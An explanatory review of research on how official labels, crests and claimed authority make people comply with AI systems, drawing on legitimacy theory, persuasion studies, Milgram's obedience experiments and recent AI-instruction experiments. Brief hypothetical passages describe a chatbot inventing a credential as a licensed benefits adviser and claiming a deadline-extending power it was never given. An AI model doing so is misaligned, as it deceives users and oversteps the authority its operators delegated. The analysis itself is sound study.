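# How Institutional Branding and Claimed Authority Make People Comply with AI Systems

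## What an official label on an AI system is and why people might obey it

An official label ties an AI system to an institution. It can be a government crest, an employer's logo, the name of an emergency service or a government web address. Institutions put these labels on chatbots, phone agents and robots so that people know whose service they are using. Some people also follow advice because it carries a ministry's name, when they would have questioned the same advice from an unknown source.

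Suppose a man has to renew his housing benefit by 14 March. He asks a chatbot on a plain website with no owner's name, and it gives the deadline as 31 March. He might check that date somewhere else. If the same model gave him the same answer on a page with the housing ministry's crest, he might wait until the end of the month to send the form and lose the benefit. The crest may make him more likely to act on the answer, even though the answer is the same.

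### Authority, compliance and obedience

A crest is an authority cue, which is anything that signals a right to instruct or a duty of care. Names, logos, uniforms, titles, web domains and a commanding tone can also be authority cues. A source label is a narrower kind of cue that states who a message comes from. Experimenters can measure the effect of the label alone by changing it while keeping the message the same. Directiveness is how far a message commands a specific act instead of informing or leaving the choice open. "Submit your form by 31 March" is more directive than "most claims fall due at the end of March". An experiment that adds a crest and also makes the wording more directive cannot show which change had the effect.

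Delegated authority is power that an institution has given to a system, such as the power to inform, recommend or decide. Claimed authority is power that a system or its operator says or implies the system has, whether or not anyone gave it. If the housing ministry set up its chatbot only to inform, and the chatbot writes that it has extended the man's deadline, it claims a power to decide that nobody delegated. The crest looks the same whether or not the chatbot has that power, so the man cannot tell from it how far the delegated authority goes.

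The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes de facto authority from normative authority. A state has de facto authority when people generally obey it because enough of them think it has the right to rule, and normative authority only if it does have that right. The entry also distinguishes practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical authorities, whose judgments are reasons to believe something. A legislature that sets a speed limit is a practical authority, and a doctor who gives a diagnosis is a theoretical one. A benefits chatbot is easy to mistake for the first kind. The ministry may have the power to set deadlines, but the chatbot only reports them, and a mistaken report does not by itself change the date in the rules. A claimant who treats the chatbot's answer as a ruling has mistaken a theoretical authority (and perhaps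 a poor one) for a practical one.

Compliance means doing what a message asks or advises, whatever the reason. Obedience is complying with an order because you believe the person giving it has the right to give it. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defined obeying as doing something because somebody told you to do it. Researchers usually see only what people do, so evidence of compliance may not be evidence of obedience. A man who files on the date a ministry's chatbot gave him may be deferring to the ministry, or the date may have suited him.

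Over-compliance is following an instruction that is wrong, harmful or not genuine, as the man with the late form does. Under-compliance is ignoring an instruction that is right and genuine, such as by deleting a real flood warning as spam. Calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how reliable the system is, guards against both. A campaign that only made people more suspicious of official messages would reduce over-compliance but increase under-compliance.

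### Four situations behind the same crest

When a ministry builds and runs its own chatbot, the ministry's crest correctly identifies who is behind it, and the ministry has authorized it at least to give information. The chatbot can still make mistakes or go beyond what the ministry set it up to do.

Perhaps more often, an institution buys access to another company's model and becomes the deployer, the organisation that offers an AI system to users under its own name. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) studied a German university that had done this, branding the system mainly by changing its interface. The crest or logo on such a system correctly identifies who offers the service, but users may also assume from it that the institution built the model or checked its answers.

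A chatbot can also invent a credential. During a conversation about rent, a general-purpose chatbot with no link to any public body might claim to be a licensed benefits adviser. No institution has given it that authority, and its operator may never have wanted it to make the claim. Because the claim appears in the chatbot's reply, checking the web address or logo would not expose it.

The remaining case is impersonation, or posing as an institution or official without permission. For example, a fraudster might copy the ministry's crest and set up a chatbot that collects claimants' bank details. Improving the ministry's own chatbot would not help the victims, because they never reach it.

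### Why a label might change what people do

Psychologists and information-systems researchers have proposed several explanations for why people might obey an official label on an AI system. The explanations can all be true at once, but they differ about when a label should matter and for whom.

People may obey an official label because they feel a duty to. In 1959 the psychologists French and Raven described legitimacy as a form of influence that works through feelings of "should", "ought to" or "has a right to". Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) apply this idea to governments in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*. In their model, people judge whether a government is trustworthy (by its leaders' motives, its competence and its performance) and whether its procedures are fair. Those judgments produce a sense of obligation, which leads people to comply. They tested the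 link between these judgments and the sense of obligation using a 2005 survey of 23,151 people in 18 African countries. People who saw their government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department.

If a crest works by calling up this sense of duty, it should work best on people who already accept the institution's right to direct them, and for instructions within the institution's remit. A housing ministry's crest should add weight to an instruction about housing benefit but little to advice about chest pain. It should also work when nobody can punish a refusal. The African data fit the general idea, but they are survey answers about whole governments, and an attitude towards the tax department is quite different from a reaction to a logo on a screen. Psychologists disagree about how much a sense of duty explains obedience even to face-to-face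 orders, as the long dispute over Stanley Milgram's experiments shows. Levi and her co-authors warn that governments have often used legitimacy, which means people's acceptance of an authority's power, for morally dubious ends, and this warning applies to any official label.

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion follows two routes. On the central route, people think through the arguments. On the peripheral route, they think little about the issue and rely on simple cues such as the source's expertise. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested this idea on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Every student heard a recording in favour of a compulsory final exam. Half learned that the exam might start the following year, when it would affect them, and half that it might start in ten years. Some heard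 that the recording drew on a report by a high-school class, and others that it drew on one by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education. The experimenters also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak.

The source mattered mostly to students whom the exam would not affect. With the exam ten years away, weak arguments from the Carnegie Commission produced an average attitude score of 0.25 (in standard-deviation units), and the same arguments from the school class produced −0.64. With the exam a year away, the scores for weak arguments were −0.38 and −0.58, a gap too small to be reliable, and strong arguments scored about 0.6 regardless of the supposed source. Students who heard no message at all scored −0.18, and the only groups that differed reliably from them were those that heard strong arguments about an exam that would affect them. So although the unaffected students' attitudes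 differed by source, the experiment does not show that the prestigious name changed those attitudes from where they had started.

A crest could mislead the man with the form even about something as important as his own housing benefit. The theory requires that people be able to evaluate a message as well as care about it, and he has very little to evaluate. The answer he gets is a date with no supporting argument, so unless he knows the regulations or looks them up, he can only judge the source. Authority cues could therefore be strong in high-stakes cases too, wherever the user cannot check the answer.

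Alon-Barkat (2019), in *Can Government Public Communications Elicit Undue Trust?*, applied the two-route theory to government symbols. Familiar symbols may distract readers or put them in a good mood, so that they examine the content less. If so, a logo should help a weak message more than a strong one, because a weak message loses more from close reading. He tested this on about 860 Israelis, who read policy plans from the country's environment ministry with its real symbols, fake symbols or none. The symbols raised trust in the plans, and more so when the plans were poorly reasoned. Earlier researchers had suggested that people transfer pleasant feelings from a symbol to whatever appears beside it. That account predicts that familiar and attractive symbols will work best, but it gives no particular reason to expect a larger effect on bad arguments. The finding is directly relevant to a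 chatbot that is sometimes wrong, although the experiment measured trust in policies, not whether anyone followed an instruction.

People might obey an AI system with an official label because they transfer their trust in the institution to the tool. They often judge an unfamiliar thing by something familiar that seems connected to it. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, define trust transfer as basing initial trust in an unknown target on its relationship with a trusted source. Stewart's earlier *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* applied the idea to links between websites, predicting that more trust would pass between two organisations the more they seemed to interact and resemble each other. Stewart and Zhang ran a preliminary test with 114 people, using a well-regarded computing magazine and an unknown laptop seller.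 A link between the two sites made people think the organisations interacted more, and people who thought so trusted the seller somewhat more, but perceived similarity made no difference to trust.

For an AI system, this predicts that a crest will help most where people trust the institution and believe it stands behind the tool, and will do little, or even harm, where they distrust the institution. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* (2025) comes closer to the case of a government chatbot. In an online experiment, 318 Chinese citizens read good or bad news about the government, then imagined asking either a human agent or a chatbot at an official service for an agency's office hours. Those who trusted the government more also trusted the service more and saw less risk in it. In general, trust in the government carried over more strongly to the human agent, and the chatbot had the advantage only when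 people saw little risk. This suggests a limit on how much a crest can increase trust in a machine, at least when people are imagining a minor enquiry and have nothing to lose.

Stewart and Zhang also considered the possibility that people who encounter an unknown organisation before a trusted one linked to it will come to think less of the trusted one. By that reasoning, a ministry that puts its crest on a bad chatbot could make people doubt its letters and staff as well.

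**Reading the label as evidence of quality.** Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, set out what they call the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. It starts from the fact that nobody can observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly. People pick up cues, such as a published accuracy figure, an explanation, a certificate or a company logo, and form a perceived trustworthiness from them. How well the perception matches the reality depends on four things:

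- whether the cue is relevant, meaning that it really goes along with the quality in question;
- whether the cue is available to the user;
- whether the user notices it;
- whether the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

A crest on a chatbot is easy to notice, and users may give it a lot of weight, but it is a weak indicator of the chatbot's accuracy. Schlicker and colleagues give brand popularity as an example of a less relevant cue, and suggest that people who know little about a system or its task may take a well-known logo as a sign of high accuracy. Their model therefore predicts the largest errors among people with little knowledge of the subject, who are often the people a benefits chatbot is for.

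The model also covers cues that pass from one person or organisation to another. A ministry examines a product, approves it, and adds its crest, and the claimant then relies on the crest instead of examining the product. This saves a great deal of effort, and most people could not examine the product anyway. The crest is a poor guide if the ministry never examined the product, or had other priorities when it did. An official who chose the chatbot because it cut telephone costs may honestly call it a success, while the claimant needs to know whether it gets dates right.

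Some people follow official messages because they fear being punished if they ignore them. Levi and her co-authors report that people are more likely to comply when they expect a state to enforce its tax rules, court decisions and laws, and especially when they believe it will catch and punish those who don't comply. This fear is different from a sense of duty, and it can affect even people who think the institution has no right to their obedience. The crest of a tax authority or a benefits office, which can fine people or stop a payment, should therefore have more effect than the logo of an equally respected museum. Fraudsters rely on the same fear when they threaten arrest or a frozen account.

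Hope of recourse is the expectation that somebody will put things right if the advice is wrong. The man with the form may reason that the ministry could hardly punish him for following its own chatbot. If this hope makes people comply, a prominent statement that the chatbot's answers are not binding should weaken the effect of the crest, because it removes that protection. The evidence is thin. *Trusting Humans or Bots?* cites earlier research in which people tended to blame the government institution rather than the AI when an AI service failed, but this doesn't show that they had relied on the institution to put things right when they used the service. A user's hope of a remedy may also have no basis in law.

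These motives are hard to separate in practice because people may respect a real ministry, trust it, recognize its crest and fear its fines all at once. To isolate one motive, an experimenter would need labels that differ in only one respect, such as the names of two equally trusted bodies, only one of which can impose a penalty.

### When it is reasonable to follow a label

It is sometimes reasonable to follow an authority without checking its reasons. Wolff disagreed, at least in moral matters, because he thought a rational person must act on their own assessment of right and wrong. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz answered with a test he called the normal justification thesis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first person's directives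 than by trying to work those reasons out alone. The man with the form already has a reason to file on time. If the ministry's answers about deadlines are more reliable than his own reading of the regulations, he does well to accept them.

Whatever produces the answer has to pass Raz's test, so the ministry's chatbot may fail even if its legal department passes easily. A crest is also only a picture, so the man can't be sure either that the message comes from the ministry or that its contents are correct.

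An invented example shows how much a crest can help with the sender. Suppose all genuine ministry messages carry the crest, and so do 80% of fakes, because copying an image is easy. Suppose also that 90% of the messages people receive in the ministry's name are genuine. Out of 1,000 messages, 900 are then genuine and crested, 80 are fake and crested, and 20 are fake with no crest. The probability that a crested message is genuine is

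0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.9 / 0.98, or about 92%.

If fraud becomes more common and only 60% of messages are genuine, the probability is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.6 / 0.92, or about 65%.

The 92% confidence comes mostly from the low rate of fraud. A reader could already have been 90% sure the message was genuine before looking at the crest, so the crest added about two percentage points. In the second case it added about five. A crest that was hard to copy would be much stronger evidence. If only 10% of fakes carried it, a crested message would be genuine about 94% of the time even at the higher level of fraud. In this example every genuine message has a crest, so a message without one must be fake. People who learned to trust the crest when fakes were rare may go on trusting it after the share of fakes has risen, since they can't detect the rise from the crest itself.

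An answer can be wrong even when it comes from the real ministry. Suppose the ministry's model gives a wrong deadline one time in ten, whether or not the page shows the crest. A man who typed in the ministry's address himself, and is certain he reached the real service, still has a 10% chance of getting a wrong date. If he is also unsure of the sender, the risk is higher. Suppose 60% of all messages are genuine, a crested message has about a 65% chance of being genuine, and every fake gives false information. A crested message is then correct with a probability of about 0.65 × 0.9, or 59%. Making the crest harder to copy would raise the 65% but would not make the ministry's model more accurate.

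An institution's crest can be evidence that an AI system is accurate if the institution makes the crest depend on how well the system performs. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) separates cues from a model or its development, such as its outputs and performance figures, from cues produced by social and organisational processes outside it. Both can justify trust if they reflect the system's ability, the intentions behind it or the integrity of the process. For example, a ministry could test its chatbot on several hundred real questions about deadlines, withdraw it from topics where it often fails, and put the crest only on answers about the remaining topics. Claimants would then have some reason to think a crested answer is more likely to be right. They have no such reason if the ministry has only changed the colours of a vendor's model and added its name, even though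 the crest is genuine.

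## Obedience experiments with human authorities

The best-known experiments on how people respond to an institution's representative are the ones Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University from August 1961 to May 1962. Milgram directly tested whether people obey a prestigious institution more readily than an unknown one in only one of his 23 conditions (versions of the experiment), and the result was unclear. Writers still often cite the experiments as evidence that people do.

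### Milgram's procedure

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes one of the earliest conditions. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns for what he said was a study of memory and learning. Each man received $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened. At the laboratory he met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat, played by a biology teacher, and a supposed fellow volunteer, who was an accountant working for Milgram. The participant and the accountant drew slips, supposedly to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the participant always got that role.

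The learner sat in the next room, strapped to a chair, with an electrode on his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". He received a real 45-volt shock, which helped convince him that the machine worked. He then tested the learner on word pairs. For every wrong answer he had to give a shock, moving up one switch each time. The learner received no shocks and followed a script, giving about three wrong answers for each right one. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and then went silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

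If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four prods to use in a fixed order. The first was "Please continue". The next two appealed to the needs of the experiment, and the last was an order: "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

None of the 40 men stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of them (65%) continued to 450. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the experiment had predicted that about 1% would go that far. Many of the men sweated, trembled or stuttered as they went on. Fear of a penalty does not explain why they obeyed, because the experimenter had no power to punish them and the money was already theirs.

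Milgram listed Yale's reputation first among the possible reasons participants obeyed. They could presume that people working at a respected university were competent and honest. He called this "background authority", and it is the part of the experiment most similar to a ministry's crest on a chatbot.

### The office in Bridgeport

To find out how much Yale's name mattered, Milgram moved the experiment to Bridgeport, a nearby industrial city. He used a sparsely furnished suite in a run-down office building and invented a firm called Research Associates of Bridgeport. Participants who asked about it learned only that it was a private company doing research for industry. He kept the same staff, pay, and mix of participants' ages and occupations. In the script he used, the learner mentions heart trouble at the start, then shouts through the wall that his heart is bothering him and demands to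 be let out.

In Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people (47.5%) went to 450 volts. Milgram had already used the heart-trouble script in two conditions at Yale, which differed only in the actors. In one, 26 of 40 people obeyed, seven more than in Bridgeport. In the other, 20 of 40 obeyed, only one more than in Bridgeport.

The usual comparison is with the first Yale group, which gives a gap of 65 − 47.5 = 17.5 percentage points. The standard error of that gap is

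√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40 + 0.475 × 0.525 / 40) ≈ 0.109, or 10.9 points.

The 95% interval is 17.5 ± 1.96 × 10.9, or about −4 to 39 points. The results are therefore compatible with Yale's name slightly reducing obedience, having no effect, or adding almost 40 points. Combining the two Yale groups narrows the gap to 10 points, with an interval from about −9 to 29. An experiment would need roughly 120 people in each place, three times as many as Milgram had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17.5 points. It is a mistake to cite Bridgeport as proof either that prestige matters or that it doesn't.

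Participants in Bridgeport still came to a laboratory, met an experimenter and sat at an impressive machine, so the move removed only some of the study's authority. Milgram suggested that people may respond to the type of institution more than to its standing, much as they will put money in a shabby bank as well as a grand one. If people respond to official chatbots the same way, replacing a famous ministry's crest with an obscure agency's might reduce compliance only a little, while removing every official mark might reduce it a lot. Milgram never ran a version with no institution behind it, so his experiments didn't test the second possibility.

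Many Yale participants said in later interviews that they would not have shocked the learner if the experiment had been held elsewhere. Yet nearly half of the participants in Bridgeport shocked the learner. People may be poor judges of how much a name influenced them, so surveys that ask users whether a logo affects their decisions may be unreliable.

### What changed obedience across the conditions

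Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of the 23 conditions, leaving out two in which obeying meant not going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to the maximum, so most people in the pool disobeyed. The researchers coded each condition for 14 properties and used logistic regression, which estimates how each property changes the odds of obeying while holding the others constant. These are some of the simple rates, before that adjustment:

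| Property of the condition | Obeyed where it was present | Obeyed in the other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit direction to raise the shocks | 12% | 49% |
| Experimenter away from the room | 33% | 46% |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting directions | 20% | 44% |
| Other teachers refused to go on | 10% | 46% |
| A fellow participant took over from the experimenter | 38% | 44% |
| Low-status setting (Bridgeport) | 48% | 43% |

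The status of the setting had no detectable effect. The paper gives two p-values for it in the adjusted analysis, 0.614 in a table and 0.301 in the text, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The text is probably right, because the test statistic in the table, 1.07, corresponds to a p-value of 0.30. The 0.614 matches the p-value for the unadjusted comparison and may be a copying error.

But pooling the data could not establish whether prestige affected obedience, because the same 40 people in Bridgeport were still the only ones tested in a low-status setting. The paper's estimate of −0.40 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.39, implies that the odds of obeying in Bridgeport were about 0.67 times those at Yale, with a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.44. That range is consistent with a large effect of prestige.

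The evidence on directiveness is much stronger. In one condition, the experimenter let participants choose any shock level, and only 1 of 40 reached the maximum of 450 volts. In another, two accomplices posing as fellow teachers kept proposing higher shocks, but the participant could hold the level down by naming a lower one, and 7 of 40 reached the maximum. Directiveness had the strongest effect of any property in the adjusted analysis. Haslam and Perry (2014), in *The Less Shocking Reality of Milgram's Experiments*, concluded that obedience is strongest when authorities give concrete directives, agree with one another and stay in close contact with the people under them.

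The 49% figure comes from people who were given orders, and the 12% figure from people who were free to choose a shock level, so those in the second group who picked a low level were not disobeying anyone. The result shows that the instructions produced the severe shocks, since people rarely chose them on their own, but it does not show that a stern instruction works better than a polite one. Some evidence suggests that it works worse. Uzelac and Yang's *Obedience to Authority* describes research by Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) in which participants became less likely to comply as the prods grew more forceful. This comparison is biased, however, because only people who had already resisted the milder prods heard the harsher ones.

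Obedience also fell when the experimenter left the laboratory and gave his orders by telephone. Only 9 of 40 people went to the maximum shock. Several others gave weaker shocks than he had ordered, and some of them assured him that they were raising the level. When he came back into the room, people who had refused to continue often began obeying again. A chatbot is more like the experimenter on the telephone than the experimenter in the room, although a robot can stand beside the person it instructs.

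In two small conditions, an accomplice posing as another participant stood in for the experimenter. In one, the experimenter was called away and gave the accomplice the authority to choose the shock levels, and 11 of 20 people obeyed. In the other, the accomplice suggested levels without having been put in charge, and 4 of 20 went to the maximum. Haslam and colleagues think the low figure reflects the lack of a clear directive, not the accomplice's lack of standing. The conditions differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. The researchers coded both stand-ins as illegitimate authorities. After adjusting for the conditions' other properties, they were surprised to find slightly higher obedience when the authority was illegitimate, though they warn that this finding may be unreliable. Their coding of the first stand-in is also debatable, because being put in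 charge by a Yale experimenter gave him some of Yale's authority.

### Uniforms in the street

Field experiments on uniforms found clearer effects of an authority cue. In *The Social Power of a Uniform* (Bickman, 1974), an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped people in the street and asked them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger or move away from a bus stop. The guard's uniform was grey and police-style, with a badge, according to the police news site Police1. People complied more with the guard than with the civilian or the milkman.

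Bickman ran a second experiment to find out why. The guard again asked people to give a dime to a stranger, sometimes where he could watch them and sometimes where he could not. Surveillance made no difference, which counts against the idea that people obeyed for fear of being caught. Bickman reasoned that the guard's power most likely came from legitimacy. But he inferred this by ruling out alternatives, and college students he surveyed rated the guard as no more powerful or legitimate than the milkman or the civilian. The students may have differed from the people in the street, or may not have known how they would react to a uniform.

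In 1984 the psychologist Brad Bushman tested whether pedestrians would obey a firefighter in uniform more often than a man in a business suit or shabby clothes. The NZ Herald reports that 150 pedestrians took part, and that 82% gave a dime for parking when the firefighter told them to, compared with 50% for the man in the suit and 45% for the shabbily dressed man. If the groups were of equal size, the 95% interval for the gap between the firefighter and the suit is about 15 to 49 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The suit had no reliable advantage over the shabby clothes. People who obeyed the firefighter often explained that he had told them to, while those who paid for the other two more often said it was the right thing to do.

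In Bushman's experiment, a sign of a public role increased compliance far more than a sign of general status, which had little effect. That fits Milgram's suggestion that people respond to the type of institution more than to its prestige. However, a firefighter has no special authority over parking money, so the uniform increased compliance even outside the firefighter's role. Similarly, a chatbot that carries an emergency service's name could make people comply with its advice on matters outside the service's expertise.

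Uniforms may also have worked well because the requests were trivial. A pedestrian has little reason to refuse a dime or to think hard about who is asking, whereas Milgram's participants could hear a man begging them to stop. Small requests may also explain why people obeyed Bickman's guard even when he wasn't watching, while obedience to Milgram's experimenter fell sharply once he left the room. The uniform studies are better evidence about minor official instructions than about ones that could do serious harm.

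### Why people obeyed

Milgram later explained his results with what he called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do. This fits some of his sessions well, including one in which a man kept asking who would take responsibility if the learner was harmed, and continued once the experimenter accepted it. If the theory is right, an official label on an AI system should increase compliance most when it lets users feel that the institution will take responsibility for the result.

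The theory does not easily explain why participants were so distressed, or why they tried to help the learner, for example by stressing the right answers. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) defends the theory but acknowledges another problem. When Milgram asked participants to divide up responsibility for the learner's suffering, the fully obedient ones assigned only slightly more to the experimenter than to themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that people who have just given severe shocks may blame themselves afterwards even if they did not at the time.

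The psychologists Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of the pooled reanalysis) and Stephen Reicher think Milgram's participants obeyed because they believed in what the experimenter was doing. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people commit harmful acts when they identify with an authority who presents those acts as virtuous, which they call engaged followership. On this account, a participant who identified with science would continue, and one who identified more with the learner would stop. Similarly, a health service's name should influence people who share its aims, and its effect should depend on whether the instruction seems to serve those aims.

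To test the theory, Reicher, Haslam and a colleague gave observers descriptions of Milgram's conditions and asked how far each would lead a participant to identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015), in *Shock Treatment*, report that obedience was higher in the conditions where observers expected more identification with the experimenter. They accept that these estimates were made long after the experiments, because Milgram never measured identification. Grzyb and Dolinski object that expert observers expected participants in the main heart-trouble condition at Yale to identify more with the learner, yet most participants obeyed. Uzelac and Yang cite the pooled reanalysis in support of engaged followership, writing that the perceived legitimacy of the science had the strongest effect, but the reanalysis's figures do not show this.

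*Engaged followership and toxic science* (Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence by changing the name of the science that participants thought they were helping. Participants assigned negative descriptions to social groups, a task that becomes more unpleasant as it goes on. *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram’s famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) reports that among 198 postgraduates, those who believed the work would advance neuroscience completed more trials than those who believed it would advance social science. The difference was smaller among 396 members of the public, and it disappeared in a third study of 382 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers suspect that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science. A label's effect may therefore depend on the public's current view of the institution, though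 it is easy to come up with this sort of explanation after a null result.

A simpler possibility is that people found it embarrassing to defy the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of Milgram's conditions in which about 11% of people gave the maximum shock when they could stop without confronting him directly, compared with about 55% when they could not. Embarrassment would help explain why far fewer people obeyed him when he gave orders by telephone. It would also mean that Milgram's figures overstate how much people will obey a chatbot, since they can close the window without offending anyone.

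### Doubts about the set-up, and later replications

Milgram reported that nearly all his participants believed the shocks were real, and that they rated the last ones an average of 13.42 on a 14-point pain scale. Later researchers are less sure that participants were convinced. Haslam and colleagues point out that Milgram's own notes suggest participants found some conditions hard to take seriously. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods, so participants faced more pressure than the published procedure implies.

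These doubts affect how to interpret the influence of Yale's name as well as the overall obedience rates. One woman told the interviewer that she feared the learner was in shock but knew the experimenter would not let anything happen to him. She trusted the institution to keep people safe, which is different from feeling obliged to obey it. A user who follows an official chatbot's risky advice might reason the same way, assuming that a ministry would never publish anything dangerous.

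Ethical rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full experiment. Jerry Burger's 2009 partial replication stopped at 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had gone on to the end. Uzelac and Yang report that 70% of Burger's participants were willing to continue past 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a 2015 Polish study, 90% of participants pressed all ten switches up to 150 volts. These figures are not comparable to Milgram's 65%, which counts people who went to 450 volts.

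Grzyb and Dolinski used the shortened procedure with 80 people in Poland. Half first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner the material. In this group, 77.5% pressed all ten switches, compared with 90% of those who only tested him. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13), but the experimenter more often had to prod the people who had taught the learner.

*Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication* (Petrova, 2026) describes the newest replication, in which Grzyb and his colleagues varied the sex of the professor giving the orders. The rate of full obedience among the 80 volunteers was 88% when the professor was a woman and 90% when the professor was a man. The researchers suggest that the role of professor matters more than the person who fills it. They also acknowledge that the experiment could have missed subtler effects because so few people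 refused. A follow-up with nearly 800 internet users, who only imagined the situation, also found no difference.

Grzyb and Dolinski also cite their own 2025 experiment, which comes closer to repeating the Bridgeport test. Some participants believed they were helping with a purely commercial marketing test, while others believed the study was scientific. Both groups obeyed at equally high rates, which is some evidence against a large effect of scientific prestige. But if nearly everyone presses the switches whatever the stated purpose, a more prestigious purpose could raise the rate only slightly.

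## Laboratory experiments in which a machine gives the orders

Researchers have put chatbots and robots in the role of experimenter, supervisor or coach and compared how much people obey them with how much people obey a human in the same role. People often obeyed the machine, but in most of these experiments they obeyed it less than they obeyed a person. A large recent experiment found no difference. Participants knew they were taking part in research, so they may have been obeying the researchers or their university as well as the machine.

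### A pointless rule from ChatGPT

In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether people follow a rule less willingly when an AI system chose it. In December 2025 they recruited 977 US adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each on a screen. One coin disappeared every second until the participant pressed a stop button and kept whatever was left. A minus sign on the screen changed to a plus after 12 seconds, and the instructions gave the rule that participants should press the button after this change.

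Someone who pressed the button at once would keep $2, while someone who followed the rule would keep at most 80 cents, so following it cost at least $1.20. Participants did not know when the sign would change, but they knew they could press the button at any time. Nobody enforced the rule, and nobody else gained or lost by it. The researchers paid each person a bonus for only one of four parts of the study, chosen at random. If each part was equally likely to be chosen, following the rule cost at least 30 cents on average.

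In the instructions, 487 participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 490 read that another US Prolific user had. Both statements had some basis, since in a pilot study 28% of 291 Prolific users said they would impose the rule, and ChatGPT chose to impose it in 45 of 100 separate chats. Participants had to identify the rule-setter correctly before they could continue, and they saw a reminder just before the coins appeared.

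The rule attributed to ChatGPT had a compliance rate of 64.3%, and the rule attributed to a person had one of 63.9%. The researchers had predicted that people would follow the person's rule more. Failing to find a difference does not prove that two rates are equal, so they also checked whether the data could rule out a gap large enough to matter. They set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, the upper end of an earlier estimate of how much experimenters can shift compliance by hinting at what they want. The 90% interval for the simple difference is

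0.4 ± 1.645 × 3.1 ≈ 0.4 ± 5 points,

which lies inside that limit. ChatGPT's name could have raised or lowered compliance by a few points, but probably not by much more.

Participants did notice who had set the rule. On average, they rated their closeness to other Prolific users at 5.7 on an 11-point scale and their closeness to ChatGPT at 3.9. Those in the human group were also more likely to feel that the rule came from a real person. Yet both groups trusted the rule-setter almost equally, slightly below the middle of the scale.

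Suri and colleagues list four possible motives for following such a rule: respect for rules in general, outside incentives, other people's expectations, and concern for other people's welfare. In the coins task, participants had an incentive to break the rule and nobody else's welfare was at stake, which leaves respect for rules and other people's expectations. The researchers asked participants what they would do if different shares of people disapproved of rule-breaking. About a third said they would follow ChatGPT's rule whatever the share. Overall, 44% said they would follow it if at most a fifth of people disapproved of breaking it, and 74% if more than four-fifths did. The answers about the human's rule were similar. Users may therefore be more likely to follow an AI system's instructions if they believe that everyone else accepts them.

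People who felt closer to the rule-setter, whether human or AI, were more willing to follow the rule in these hypothetical questions. In the coins task, they followed it only four or five percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

The experiment compares a machine, ChatGPT, with a human, a stranger on Prolific. Neither is an institution, so the experiment does not test the effect of an official label. ChatGPT is a famous brand, but nobody has given it authority to make rules about coins. To test a label, researchers would have to attribute the rule to ChatGPT in both groups and add an institution's name in only one.

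Both groups also read the rule in the researchers' instructions. In an earlier run of the coins task, where the experimenter set the rule, 58% of people followed it. In another experiment by the same researchers, compliance was about the same whether the rule came from the experimenter, a political ally, a political opponent or an anonymous stranger. Perhaps most people will follow a simple rule whoever sets it, or perhaps they treat any rule in the instructions as the researchers' rule and pay little attention to its supposed author. In the second case, the ChatGPT result would be much less informative about the authority of AI.

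### Unethical instructions from an AI supervisor

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2023) reports four experiments with 1,701 participants in total. Employees consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI than when it was a human. The result held in the fourth experiment, which gave participants real incentives. The size of the difference depended partly on people's age and on their general tendency to comply without dissent.

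One possible reason for the conflict with the coins task is that following an unethical instruction usually harms someone else. Concern for the victim gives people a reason to refuse, and overcoming it may take more authority than getting them to wait 12 seconds for a sign to change. If human supervisors have more authority than AI ones, the difference might show only when people have a strong reason to refuse. Suri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, suggesting that people might react more strongly to an AI rule-setter if the rule concerned fairness, discrimination or safety, or if following it affected others.

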